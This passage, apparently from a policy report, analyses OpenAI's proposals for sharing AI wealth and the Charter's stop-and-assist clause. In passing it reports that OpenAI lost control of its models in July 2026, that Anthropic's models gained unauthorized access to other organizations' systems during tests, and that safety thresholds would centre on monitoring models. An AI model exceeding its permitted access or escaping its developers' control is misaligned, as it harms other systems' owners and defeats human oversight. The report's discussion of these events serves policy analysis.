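A free ChatGPT account also gives people computing capacity, but they can't sell what they don't use. The Windfall Clause would collect money from developers, but it leaves open whether any of it would go to individuals.

### The American Equity Fund

Altman (2021) gave his most detailed plan in *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay about the United States. He expected AI to shift income from workers to the owners of companies and land, so he proposed taxing companies and land. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. An American Equity Fund would distribute the shares and dollars to every citizen over 18.

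He estimated that each adult would get about $13,500 a year after a decade, and his arithmetic is right. He started with companies worth $50 trillion and land worth $30 trillion, assumed that both values would double, and took off 15% because the tax would lower them. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. Without the doubling, each would get $6,800.

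Altman preferred a tax paid in shares because companies can hide profits or move them abroad, and because people who own shares want the companies to do well. Existing investors would pay for the tax gradually, as their share of each company shrank. After ten years, the stake of an investor who never bought or sold a share would be about 22% smaller.

He also wanted to ban people from selling their future payments or borrowing against them. Russia's experience in the 1990s shows why. Its government gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs cheaply to buyers who ended up controlling the companies.

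### Universal basic compute

By May 2024 Altman was wondering whether people should get computing capacity instead of money. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes his suggestion on the All-In podcast that everybody could get a slice of the computing power behind GPT-7, a future model. They could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He called this universal basic compute, but in the quoted remarks he didn't say how big the slice would be or who would pay for it.

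In July 2025, Altman said on episode *#599* of the comedian Theo Von's podcast, This Past Weekend, that free access to a very capable model might be enough to spread wealth widely. If most of the value went to the owners of the computers instead, he thought society would need a new economic model. When Von asked whether it would be "an American thing", Altman gave a numerical example that covered the whole world.

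In the example, the world generates 20 quintillion tokens a year. The market gets 12 quintillion, and 8 billion people divide the other 8 quintillion equally. Altman said that each person would get 1 trillion tokens, but the correct figure is 1 billion:

**8,000,000,000,000,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1,000,000,000**

For everyone to get a trillion tokens, the world would have to share out a thousand times as many. Altman was making up numbers as he spoke, and he called the proposal "a crazy idea" that might be a bad one. But it is the only one of his proposals that explicitly includes everyone on Earth.

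### What a billion tokens would be worth

At OpenAI's developer prices for GPT-6 Luna, a billion tokens would be worth $100 as input or $500 as output. The output price fits the example better because Altman described tokens as words that an AI generates. Average income is about $500 for ten months in Malawi and for two days in the United States.

The value also depends on the model. If a stronger model cost $20 per million output tokens, the same share would be worth $20,000. A company that promised everyone a billion tokens without naming a model could keep its promise by providing its cheapest one.

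Few people could use a billion tokens a year. Someone who sends ChatGPT ten messages a day, as in the earlier estimate of what a free user costs, gets about 1.4 million output tokens a year, so a billion would last almost 700 years. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest internal user goes through 100 billion tokens a month, which would take 1,200 people's annual shares. Most people would want to sell nearly everything they received, mainly to companies and a few very heavy users.

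If everyone sold their tokens, the price would fall. Suppose that people at first leave their tokens unused and the market's 12 quintillion sell for Luna's output price of $0.50 per million, or $6 trillion in total. If everyone then sells, 20 quintillion tokens are on the market. How far the price falls depends on how many more tokens buyers want as tokens get cheaper. If buyers' total spending stays at $6 trillion, the price drops to $0.30 per million and each person's share is worth $300 instead of $500. Developers' income falls from $6 trillion to $3.6 trillion, and the public gets the other $2.4 trillion.

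Even $300 is probably far too high for today's market, because $6 trillion is about 150 times OpenAI's current annual revenue. Buyers would have to find profitable uses for much more AI output than they buy now. Cheaper tokens would still help people who use AI, including those who sold their share, but the sellers would get less money for food or rent.

Technical progress would also lower the value of a fixed number of tokens, as the tenfold drop in the price of Anthropic's cheapest model suggests. A right to a fixed percentage of the world's AI capacity would hold its value better, because it would provide more tokens as they got cheaper to produce.

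Equal numbers of tokens would give people different amounts of text, depending on their language. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, an Amharic speaker who used their share would get about a seventh as much text as an English speaker, though both could sell their shares for the same price.

### Public wealth funds and the 5% proposal

In April 2026, OpenAI returned to the idea of company ownership in a policy paper recommending a Public Wealth Fund. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and the fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to American citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI's promise to include people who have no investments.

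OpenAI's summary page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The company's public policy agenda in June listed public wealth funds among the ideas it wanted to develop with policymakers, but gave no percentage. Tech Policy Press dismissed the April paper as a "policymercial", or marketing presented as policy, citing a section on helping workers start businesses with AI that gave the government no role. That criticism applies less to the wealth fund, which would need a government to run it and would cost OpenAI's shareholders money if the company contributed.

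In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large American developers would each contribute the same percentage (Quartz, 2026). The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. None of the other companies had indicated that it would take part, and the arrangement might need an act of Congress. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary.

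In June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would give the public a stake in AI companies through a one-time 50% tax on their equity, according to Fortune (2026). The idea came from an article by the law professor Jeremy Bearer-Friend and a co-author, which didn't specify a rate. In GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert*, Bearer-Friend describes a trust that would receive the stock and send every American an annual cheque, while the companies would still owe ordinary corporate tax.

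An essay at the LPE Project argues that companies could legally pay a tax in newly issued shares, because the Supreme Court in 1929 let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. A company would have to double its number of shares to give the public half of its stock this way. Existing owners' stakes would halve, with the OpenAI Foundation's falling from about 22% to 11%.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization, as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. A government with half the voting shares could control a company. A 5% stake wouldn't give the government control, but it would give the government a financial interest in its own regulatory decisions. Axios points out that the government might then have a reason not to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

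OpenAI could benefit from that conflict of interest. The Financial Times story appeared days after the government had asked the company to limit access to GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Next Web (2026) reports that Altman had privately raised the idea of a government stake with officials well before then. He had also proposed public ownership of company shares in 2021. He probably believes in the idea, and it also suits OpenAI, which wants the government's goodwill.

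### How much each person would get

A 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $62.5 billion at the company's November valuation, reported in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The table assumes an annual payout of 4% of a fund's value and populations of 340 million for the United States and 8.2 billion for the world.

The larger funds are based on an estimate from Sanders's office, reported by Tom's Hardware, that half the AI companies covered by his bill would be worth $7 trillion.

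| Fund | Value | Paid out each year | Per American | Per person if shared worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $7 | $0.30 |
| 5% of the companies in Sanders's plan | $700 billion | $28 billion | $82 | $3.40 |
| 50% of those companies | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $824 | $34 |

Sanders's office promises every American $1,000 a year, which would require his fund to pay out nearly 5% of its value each year. That value could also fall once investors learned they were about to lose half their shares.

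A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $184 per American, while Alaska's fund, the model for the proposal, holds more than $100,000 per resident. OpenAI also loses money, so a fund that held only its stock would have to sell shares to pay anyone, unless OpenAI began paying dividends.

Share prices can change quickly too. The US government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake's value rose to $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks. A broader fund would be safer, and would still gain if chipmakers or AI's business customers earned most of the profits. Vinod Khosla, founder of Khosla Ventures, has suggested pooling 10% of every public company, according to the basic-income advocate Santens.

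A pledge to benefit everyone doesn't require paying everyone the same amount. Splitting a $2.5 billion fund equally among everyone on Earth would make little sense, because each person would get about 30 cents, and sending it could cost more than that. The same money could give $1,000 each to 2.5 million of the world's poorest households, before delivery costs.

### What World shows about delivery

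A universal share needs a way to check that each person claims only once. World, a project Altman co-founded to do this, launched as Worldcoin in July 2023. A metal sphere called an Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the pattern into a code. World compares the code with those of people already registered and rejects duplicates. In most countries it has given people a cryptocurrency for signing up, and its founders have suggested that the system could one day distribute a basic income funded by AI.

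World had verified about 17 million people by late 2025, up from roughly two million at its launch. That is a lot for a private identity project but only about 0.2% of humanity. At the same average pace, registering everyone would take more than a thousand years. India's government has issued its biometric identity number, Aadhaar, to more than 1.3 billion people, so the technology can work at a much larger scale when a government runs it.

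Regulators objected mainly to how World collected biometric data and obtained consent:

| Place | Action | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | The government suspended sign-ups in August 2023; a court ordered World to delete Kenyans' biometric data in May 2025 | No adequate privacy assessment; payment as an inducement to consent |
| Spain | The data protection authority ordered a temporary halt in March 2024 | Too little information, data from minors, and no way to withdraw consent |
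| Hong Kong | The privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024 | Collection of face and iris images was excessive |
| Brazil | The data protection authority banned payment for scans in January 2025 | Payment could stop people, especially poor people, from consenting freely |

World replies that it deletes the images by default and that people can prove they are human without revealing their names. Better encryption would reduce the privacy risk, but it wouldn't answer Brazil's objection. The people who most needed the money would find a $300 share hardest to refuse, and nobody can replace an iris if the data leak. A fairer scheme would let people prove their identity in several ways and wouldn't require an iris scan for payment.

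World's cryptocurrency also shows the risk of relying on resale for income. Its price peaked above $11 in March 2024 and was below $1 by the end of 2025. Recipients' sales may not have caused the fall, since cryptocurrency prices move for many reasons, but people who had counted on the token as income would have lost most of that income. Tokens for AI should hold some value because they have a practical use.

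About 2.2 billion people don't use the internet, so they couldn't use computing capacity directly. They could authorize an agent to sell their share and could receive the money by mobile phone, but the agent would take a fee and might cheat people who couldn't check the price. Roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, so distributing shares based on existing documents would also leave many people out.

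Governments could take the share from people who did receive it by taxing token sales heavily, making citizens sell to an official buyer at a low price, or blocking the service. OpenAI already refuses to serve countries that together have 21% of the world's population, and sanctions would make it hard to pay people in some of those countries for their tokens.

The US government could also block people from using their shares. If the shares had been capacity on Anthropic's newest models, the June 2026 order against foreign users would have frozen them for 96% of humanity. A worldwide scheme would therefore need data centres in several countries, or a promise to pay cash whenever a government cut people off.

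### Compute or cash

Economists usually start by assuming that cash is at least as useful as a gift that costs the same, because the recipient can use the cash to buy the gift. A parent who needs medicine would have to sell tokens first, probably at a discount. Cash also has a much better record. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya. Each dollar raised local economic activity by roughly $2.50, and prices hardly increased. Nobody has run a comparable trial of universal basic compute.

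Altman himself helped fund a trial of cash payments. TechSpot reports that it gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. The results, published in July 2024, showed that Americans who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than those who got $50, and spent more on basic needs like food, rent and transport. Critics of a basic income can cite the reduction in work.

Some good arguments support giving goods instead of money. In a 2008 review, Janet Currie and Firouz Gahvari discuss cases in which giving goods reaches needy people more accurately or lowers prices for everyone else. Jesse Cunha and colleagues found in an experiment in Mexican villages that food aid lowered local prices relative to cash. Giving out tokens could make AI cheaper in a similar way, but only if it added to the supply. If developers cut their own production in response, or would have sold the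 same tokens anyway, the price might not fall.

On Von's podcast, Altman said he would rather own a share of what AI creates than just get a monthly cheque, because people need a say in where the future goes. People could pool their tokens for an art project, for example. But a token gives its owner no vote on what a developer builds or how safely. Ordinary shares usually carry votes, although a public fund would probably cast them on citizens' behalf.

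Giving people a share of computing capacity could also protect them if AI did most of the world's work and access to it became scarce. A fixed cash payment might then buy less and less AI, while a percentage of capacity would keep its purchasing power. For now, the price of AI is falling fast, so people have more reason to worry about affording rent than about affording AI.

Universal basic compute would suit OpenAI commercially if governments bought the tokens from developers. A Slashdot reader compared OpenAI's interest in the proposal to farm lobbies' interest in food aid, since both policies guarantee the supplier a market. If developers had to give the tokens away, as in Altman's example, they would lose sales instead. Altman hasn't specified which arrangement he means.

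### Which proposals stop at the border

OpenAI's mission covers all of humanity, but most of the plans from its chief executive and policy staff cover one country.

| Proposal | Who would benefit | How developed it is |
|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund, 2021 | American citizens over 18 | Tax rates, a payment estimate and a phase-in |
| Universal basic compute, 2024 | "Everybody", undefined | A remark on a podcast |
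| Equal division of tokens, 2025 | Everyone on Earth | An example with a mistake in the arithmetic |
| Public Wealth Fund, 2026 | American citizens | An outline in a policy paper |
| 5% of AI companies, 2026 | The American public | Preliminary talks with the government |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | Americans | A bill with a tax rate |

The proposals that include foreigners are the least developed, partly because the US government can tax OpenAI and pay Americans, but no world government exists to do the same for everyone. Sanders also represents American voters and never promised to serve humanity. OpenAI did make that promise, and it acknowledges the problem. In its April paper, OpenAI focuses mostly on the United States but calls for solutions that "must ultimately be global", The Decoder notes.

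The 5% plan could reduce the money available to people outside the United States. If OpenAI issued new shares to give the government 5%, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would lose about $14 billion in value at the November price. The Foundation can spend its money abroad, while the government's fund would pay only Americans.

OpenAI could reduce this loss by setting aside part of any contribution for people abroad. If it gave 4% to the American fund and 1% to an international one, the international fund would get $12.5 billion. At a 4% payout, that fund could spend $500 million a year on cash for poor households or on AI services they had asked for. Congress might object to the smaller American share, but if OpenAI's board and shareholders agreed, the company could create the international fund without waiting for a law.

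## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

Most of OpenAI's pledges concern what it will do if it succeeds in building AGI. Its 2018 Charter also contains a stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is about to build AGI first. Keeping this promise would probably require the company to give up more than keeping all the others combined.

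### What the clause requires

In the sentence before the promise, OpenAI explains that it worries the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves too little time for safety precautions. If one company drops out and helps the leader, the leader can be more careful.

OpenAI's promise applies to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI defines AGI but none of the other terms in this condition.

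"Value-aligned" could mean that the rival also wants AGI to benefit all of humanity, or only that its aims are acceptable. The difference would matter if the rival openly put one country's interests first. "Safety-conscious" could describe a company's attitude or its record. A company can employ many safety researchers and still lose control of its models, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

OpenAI gives a number only for how close the rival must be. It says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but this is an example, so OpenAI could act earlier or later.

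It also isn't clear what counts as success. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Both rivals pass the better-than-even threshold if success means building AGI at all, because one company can still build it after another has. If success means building it first, the three chances can't add up to more than 100%, so three equally matched companies would have at most 33% each and neither rival would pass.

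The words "before we do" are ambiguous too. If they mean that the rival gets close to AGI while OpenAI is still far from it, OpenAI owes nothing as long as it stays near the front. If they mean that the rival is likely to build AGI first, the promise also applies when OpenAI is only slightly behind. The broader reading fits OpenAI's reason better, because a race is most dangerous when the competitors are nearly level.

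OpenAI doesn't say who would decide whether the promise applies, what evidence would count or when the decision would have to be made. It leaves the form of assistance to "case-by-case agreements", so it could offer anything from a safety paper to its staff and computers. It also doesn't say whether it would have to withdraw ChatGPT or only stop developing more capable models.

### Where the clause came from and whether it still stands

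In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI that drew on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. According to Tech Brew's summary, the notes show that Amodei pushed for the clause and made it his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft could veto any merger under the clause.

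If Amodei is right, OpenAI let an investor block the most drastic form of assistance just over a year after promising to assist. The veto wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from halting its own work or sharing research, and later contracts with Microsoft may have ended it. Amodei runs the company most likely to benefit from the clause today. Tech Brew doesn't report a reply from Altman about the veto.

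OpenAI has published the clause since 2018. The Charter still included it in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain found it on OpenAI's website in September. Some accounts of the investigation get this wrong. gentic.news' *New Yorker Exposes OpenAI's 'Merge & Assist' Clause, Internal Safety Conflicts* (2026), an AI-generated article, calls the clause secret and says OpenAI's original governing documents "once contained" it.

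The 2026 principles omit the clause. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. He doesn't promise to stop competing with those efforts or to help them win. He also doesn't explain the omission, though he promises to be open about changes to OpenAI's principles.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

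OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to publish the Charter but doesn't clearly require it to follow the clause. It may not even require OpenAI to keep the clause in the Charter, because the California Attorney General's text refers to the Charter "as published at" its web address. If that means the version online in October 2025, OpenAI would break the agreement by replacing it with a version that lacked the clause. If it means whatever version OpenAI currently posts there, the company could delete the clause and still comply.

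The Charter isn't among the documents that the PBC needs the nonprofit's approval to amend, and California's right to advance notice of a change of mission doesn't cover it either.

California would have a better argument under the rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. OpenAI put the clause under the heading "Long-term safety" and justified it by the need for safety precautions, so deciding whether to assist a qualifying rival is arguably a safety issue. Directors then couldn't refuse just because assistance would reduce the value of OpenAI's shares. But they could refuse because they thought humanity would be better off if OpenAI kept competing, and that judgement would be hard to challenge in court.

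The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could enforce part of the promise. It can halt the release of a model, which would partly stop OpenAI from competing, but the agreement doesn't give it the power to make OpenAI assist a rival.

The nonprofit's board might be able to arrange some assistance itself. It makes the final decision on which staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs from the PBC, so it could ask for a team of safety researchers and lend them to a rival. It probably couldn't hand over OpenAI's most valuable models, because any access to the company's advanced research must preserve the value of the company's intellectual property.

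A qualifying rival has no contract that entitles it to OpenAI's help. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its annual mission report that it is still committed to the clause, and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

### The merger talks with Anthropic in 2023

Just after firing Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's board asked Amodei, the CEO of its rival Anthropic, about taking the job and potentially merging the companies, according to two people briefed on the matter cited in Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023). Amodei declined both. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* described the proposed merger as part of an effort to persuade him to take the job.

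Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director when the board fired Sam Altman. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he recalled a proposal, made the weekend after the firing, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, joined a call with the board. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive.

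The talks were very brief. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever said Anthropic was excited at first but raised practical obstacles, though he didn't know what they were. The institute also says he named Helen Toner, another director, as the person who suggested the merger, a claim she disputed on social media. But Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Drew also covered the testimony in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

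Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone invoked the stop-and-assist clause. The board needed a new chief executive, and no director is known to have argued that Anthropic was close to building AGI.

Sutskever recalled one argument that resembles the clause's reasoning. When executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The Charter gives her some support, because in it OpenAI says it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he didn't think she was right then.

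The crisis also showed that even if a board gives a rival computers and research, it can't make employees work there. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and Microsoft offered to hire them.

### Whether a rival has already triggered the clause

In March 2026, a blogger at Mlumiste argued that OpenAI had already met the conditions for stopping. The blogger cited Altman's forecasts as evidence that AGI was near and a chatbot leaderboard as evidence that rivals were ahead.

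The first forecast doesn't support the argument well. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) calls it "conceivable" that AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. The blogger's quotation leaves out that qualification, which turns a possibility into a prediction. Even if it were a prediction, the ten years would run until 2033, well beyond the two years in the Charter's example.

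Altman's more recent forecast, that OpenAI would have what he calls AGI by the end of 2026, is better evidence. He may be too optimistic, and he has commercial reasons to sound confident. But OpenAI has to judge for itself whether AGI is near, so its chief executive's forecast is relevant. The forecast doesn't show that a rival will reach AGI first, because Altman was predicting OpenAI's own success.

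The leaderboard is weak evidence of a rival's lead. Chatbot leaderboards typically rank models by which of two anonymous answers people prefer. That measures how much people like a model's answers, not how much economically valuable work it could do on its own. A small lead can disappear with the next release, and the ranking leaves out unreleased models. It also doesn't measure whether the company in first place is safety-conscious.

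The case that the clause has taken effect isn't much stronger in late 2026. Anthropic is the most obvious candidate for the rival OpenAI would have to assist. Its stated purpose is similar to OpenAI's, and it kept Claude Mythos from the general public because it judged the safeguards against misuse inadequate. But its models have gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests, and it restricts whom it serves partly to promote American and allied interests. A reasonable assessor could still judge it value-aligned and safety-conscious.

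It is much harder to show that Anthropic is ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic released their flagship models less than three weeks apart in September. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which may have helped its rivals catch up or overtake it. The companies' unreleased models would be better evidence, but outsiders can't compare them.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that it lacks some of the information it would need to apply the clause. In its essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), it complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. If so, it can't reliably tell which of them are safety-conscious.

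On the public evidence, no rival has clearly triggered the clause. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can reach it first, and the clause no longer applies. OpenAI therefore has a reason to claim it is ahead, as well as a reason to find fault with its rivals' safety. An independent judge would reduce both incentives.

### A procedure that could work

OpenAI could make the clause usable by deciding in advance what evidence it would need, who would assess that evidence and what help it would give. The procedure below is one way to do this.

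A review would begin when independent tests showed that a rival's best model outperformed OpenAI's on long, economically valuable tasks, or when a director of the nonprofit requested one. Both companies would have to let the assessors test unreleased models and inspect records of computing capacity and safety incidents. If the rival refused, OpenAI would have no good way to establish that the rival qualified.

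A panel of outside experts with no shares in or contracts with any AI developer would estimate the rival's chances of building AGI within two years and of building it before OpenAI. It would also judge the rival's safety against a published standard. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft relied on a similar panel to verify AGI. California's attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review certain major transactions, and OpenAI could agree to have the panel hired the same way.

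**Decision.** The nonprofit's board would decide within 30 days. Most of its directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would have to decide whether to hold back a company they help to run. The two who don't, Kolter and Christiano, could make a recommendation, and the full board would have to publish its reasons if it rejected their advice. This would give them influence without giving two people sole control over the future of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

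**Assistance.** The help would increase as the evidence became stronger:

| Panel's finding | What OpenAI would provide | What OpenAI would stop |
|---|---|---|
| A safe rival has at least a 25% chance of building AGI within two years | Safety research, test methods and incident reports | Nothing |
| The chance is above 50%, and the rival is likely to finish before OpenAI | Safety and security staff on loan | Training models more capable than the rival's |
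| A second review three months later reaches the same conclusion | Computing power, and support for staff who choose to move | All development of more capable models |

OpenAI could continue to sell its existing products at every stage. Its customers would keep their service, and the revenue could pay for the assistance.

The three-month wait uses up an eighth of the two-year period. Waiting longer would reduce the risk of helping the wrong company, but the help might come too late. If the panel later changed its mind, OpenAI could recall its staff and computers but not the research it had shared. The first stage therefore includes only safety work, though some safety research can also make a model more capable.

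The contract should specify how much computing power OpenAI would provide, and let the panel check that the rival received it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's reporting, the team got about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

### Legal obstacles and reluctant rivals

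Competition law could block some of this assistance. A company can generally decide on its own to leave a market, but an agreement between competitors that one will stop competing is among the clearest violations of American antitrust law. OpenAI would therefore need to keep its decision to stop separate from any agreement to help, and it couldn't ask the rival for anything in return.

Joint safety research is easier to justify. US courts weigh a genuine research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and companies that notify the authorities about the venture can limit the damages they might owe. Companies planning a merger would have to notify the government in advance, and regulators might try to block one between two leading AI companies. OpenAI could ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned agreement before lending any staff. It could also ask Congress for a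 narrow exemption, which would be easier to get before competitors had a particular deal to oppose.

Investors would object too. If halting development halved OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, the OpenAI Foundation's 22% stake would lose about $138 billion in value and the other owners' shares would lose nearly $490 billion. Shareholders could argue that the directors had failed to give their interests proper weight.

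OpenAI would have a reasonable defence. Directors of a PBC have wide discretion, and investors could have read the clause before they bought their shares. The defence would be stronger if OpenAI described the clause and the procedure in its stock market listing documents, so that new shareholders knew what they were accepting. Disclosure wouldn't help against an investor with a contractual veto like the one Amodei described, so OpenAI should check its existing contracts for such rights and refuse to grant new ones.

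Several rivals might qualify for OpenAI's help at once. If Anthropic and Google were equally close to AGI, giving computing power to one would put more pressure on the other and make the race worse. OpenAI could share safety research with both and lend staff only if one was clearly ahead. If neither was clearly ahead, OpenAI would do better to encourage them to slow down together.

A rival might also decline help, as Amodei declined the merger in 2023. It might distrust OpenAI's staff, fear leaks or worry about antitrust law. OpenAI could still stop developing more capable models and publish its safety research, but that would remove one of the rival's main competitors without letting OpenAI see how careful the rival was being. Before stopping, OpenAI could reasonably require the rival to accept outside safety monitors. The Charter includes no such requirement, but a rival that refused all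 outside monitoring would hardly seem safety-conscious.

### Whether to help one leader or keep many competitors

The best argument for keeping the clause is that it follows from OpenAI's mission. Humanity doesn't need OpenAI in particular to build AGI. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for sometimes describing its mission as building AGI, when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, no matter who builds it. If a careful rival is about to build AGI, competing with it might make AGI somewhat less safe and bring humanity little benefit.

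A developer that expected OpenAI's help under the clause would also have less reason to cut corners to stay ahead, and might make a similar promise in return. Even if nobody ever triggers the clause, preparing for it would give OpenAI a reason to learn how its rivals handle safety.

In their November 2026 essay, Altman and Brockman argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They want many companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". They don't mention the stop-and-assist clause, which is hard to reconcile with that aim. If OpenAI dropped out and gave its computing power to the leader, it could help create the kind of dominant company they warn about.

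There are other reasons to want several developers. OpenAI might choose the wrong rival to assist, or the rival might become less careful without a close competitor. Different companies may find different safety problems, and governments and customers can turn to another supplier if one company behaves badly.

Which side is more persuasive depends on what happens after someone builds AGI. If several companies reach it within months of each other, competition could continue, and OpenAI would do little for humanity by dropping out. The close timing of recent releases makes this plausible. But if the first company could use AGI to improve its own models much faster than anyone else, a small lead could become permanent. In that case, OpenAI wouldn't preserve competition for long by staying in the race, and it could leave the winner less time to be careful.

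Under the clause, OpenAI could support competition among several developers now and still help a safe rival once that rival is close to building AGI. To prevent that help from concentrating power, it could offer computing resources only if the rival accepted outside oversight and agreed to give others access to the resulting system.

### Shared standards and pauses as substitutes

OpenAI has increasingly proposed ways for all developers to slow down together. Its 2023 essay on superintelligence suggested that governments could set up a project that many existing efforts could join, or that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. An international agency would inspect the most powerful systems. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reports that the company later called for shared safety principles and ways to reduce competitive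 pressure between developers.

In the more specific November 2026 essay, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the focus would be on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and said the details would matter a lot.

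To measure capability, OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If the text contains *N* tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability *p*, the formula is:

**perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over all N tokens)**

A model that always gives the correct next token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options.

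Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but companies' scores aren't directly comparable if they use different tokenizers. Suppose one model splits a passage into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 10, while another splits it into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 6.3. Both predict the whole passage equally well, even though the second has a much better score. Developers could correct for this by measuring prediction per character. They would also need text that none of the models had seen in training, and other tests to show whether a model that predicts text well can also hack a server.

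Shared standards could serve the clause's purpose better than the clause itself. If OpenAI dropped out under the clause, the leader would still have to worry about every other competitor. A common threshold would make all the companies stop at the same point until they had adequate safeguards, so none would lose its position by being careful. But this would work only if every leading developer joined and someone checked that they complied. The essay names no threshold score, deadline or enforcer.

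A standard also wouldn't fulfil the promise OpenAI made in 2018, because a company could meet every threshold without competing any less or helping anyone. If OpenAI now thinks standards are the better approach, it could amend the Charter and explain why, as Altman's promise of openness seems to require.

A pause by one company also falls short of the promise. OpenAI's September pause included no help for a rival. If OpenAI was behind, the pause may have made it easier for the leader to be careful, which is the clause's purpose. If it was ahead, a less careful company might have taken the lead. By the Charter's reasoning, losing ground to an equally careful rival would hurt OpenAI's shareholders more than its mission.

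A shared standard among developers could require whichever company first passes a threshold to give the others the safety methods it used, such as a better way to monitor its models. This would be a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than giving up the race, so its willingness to accept such a rule would be a fair test of whether it still believes in helping its rivals.
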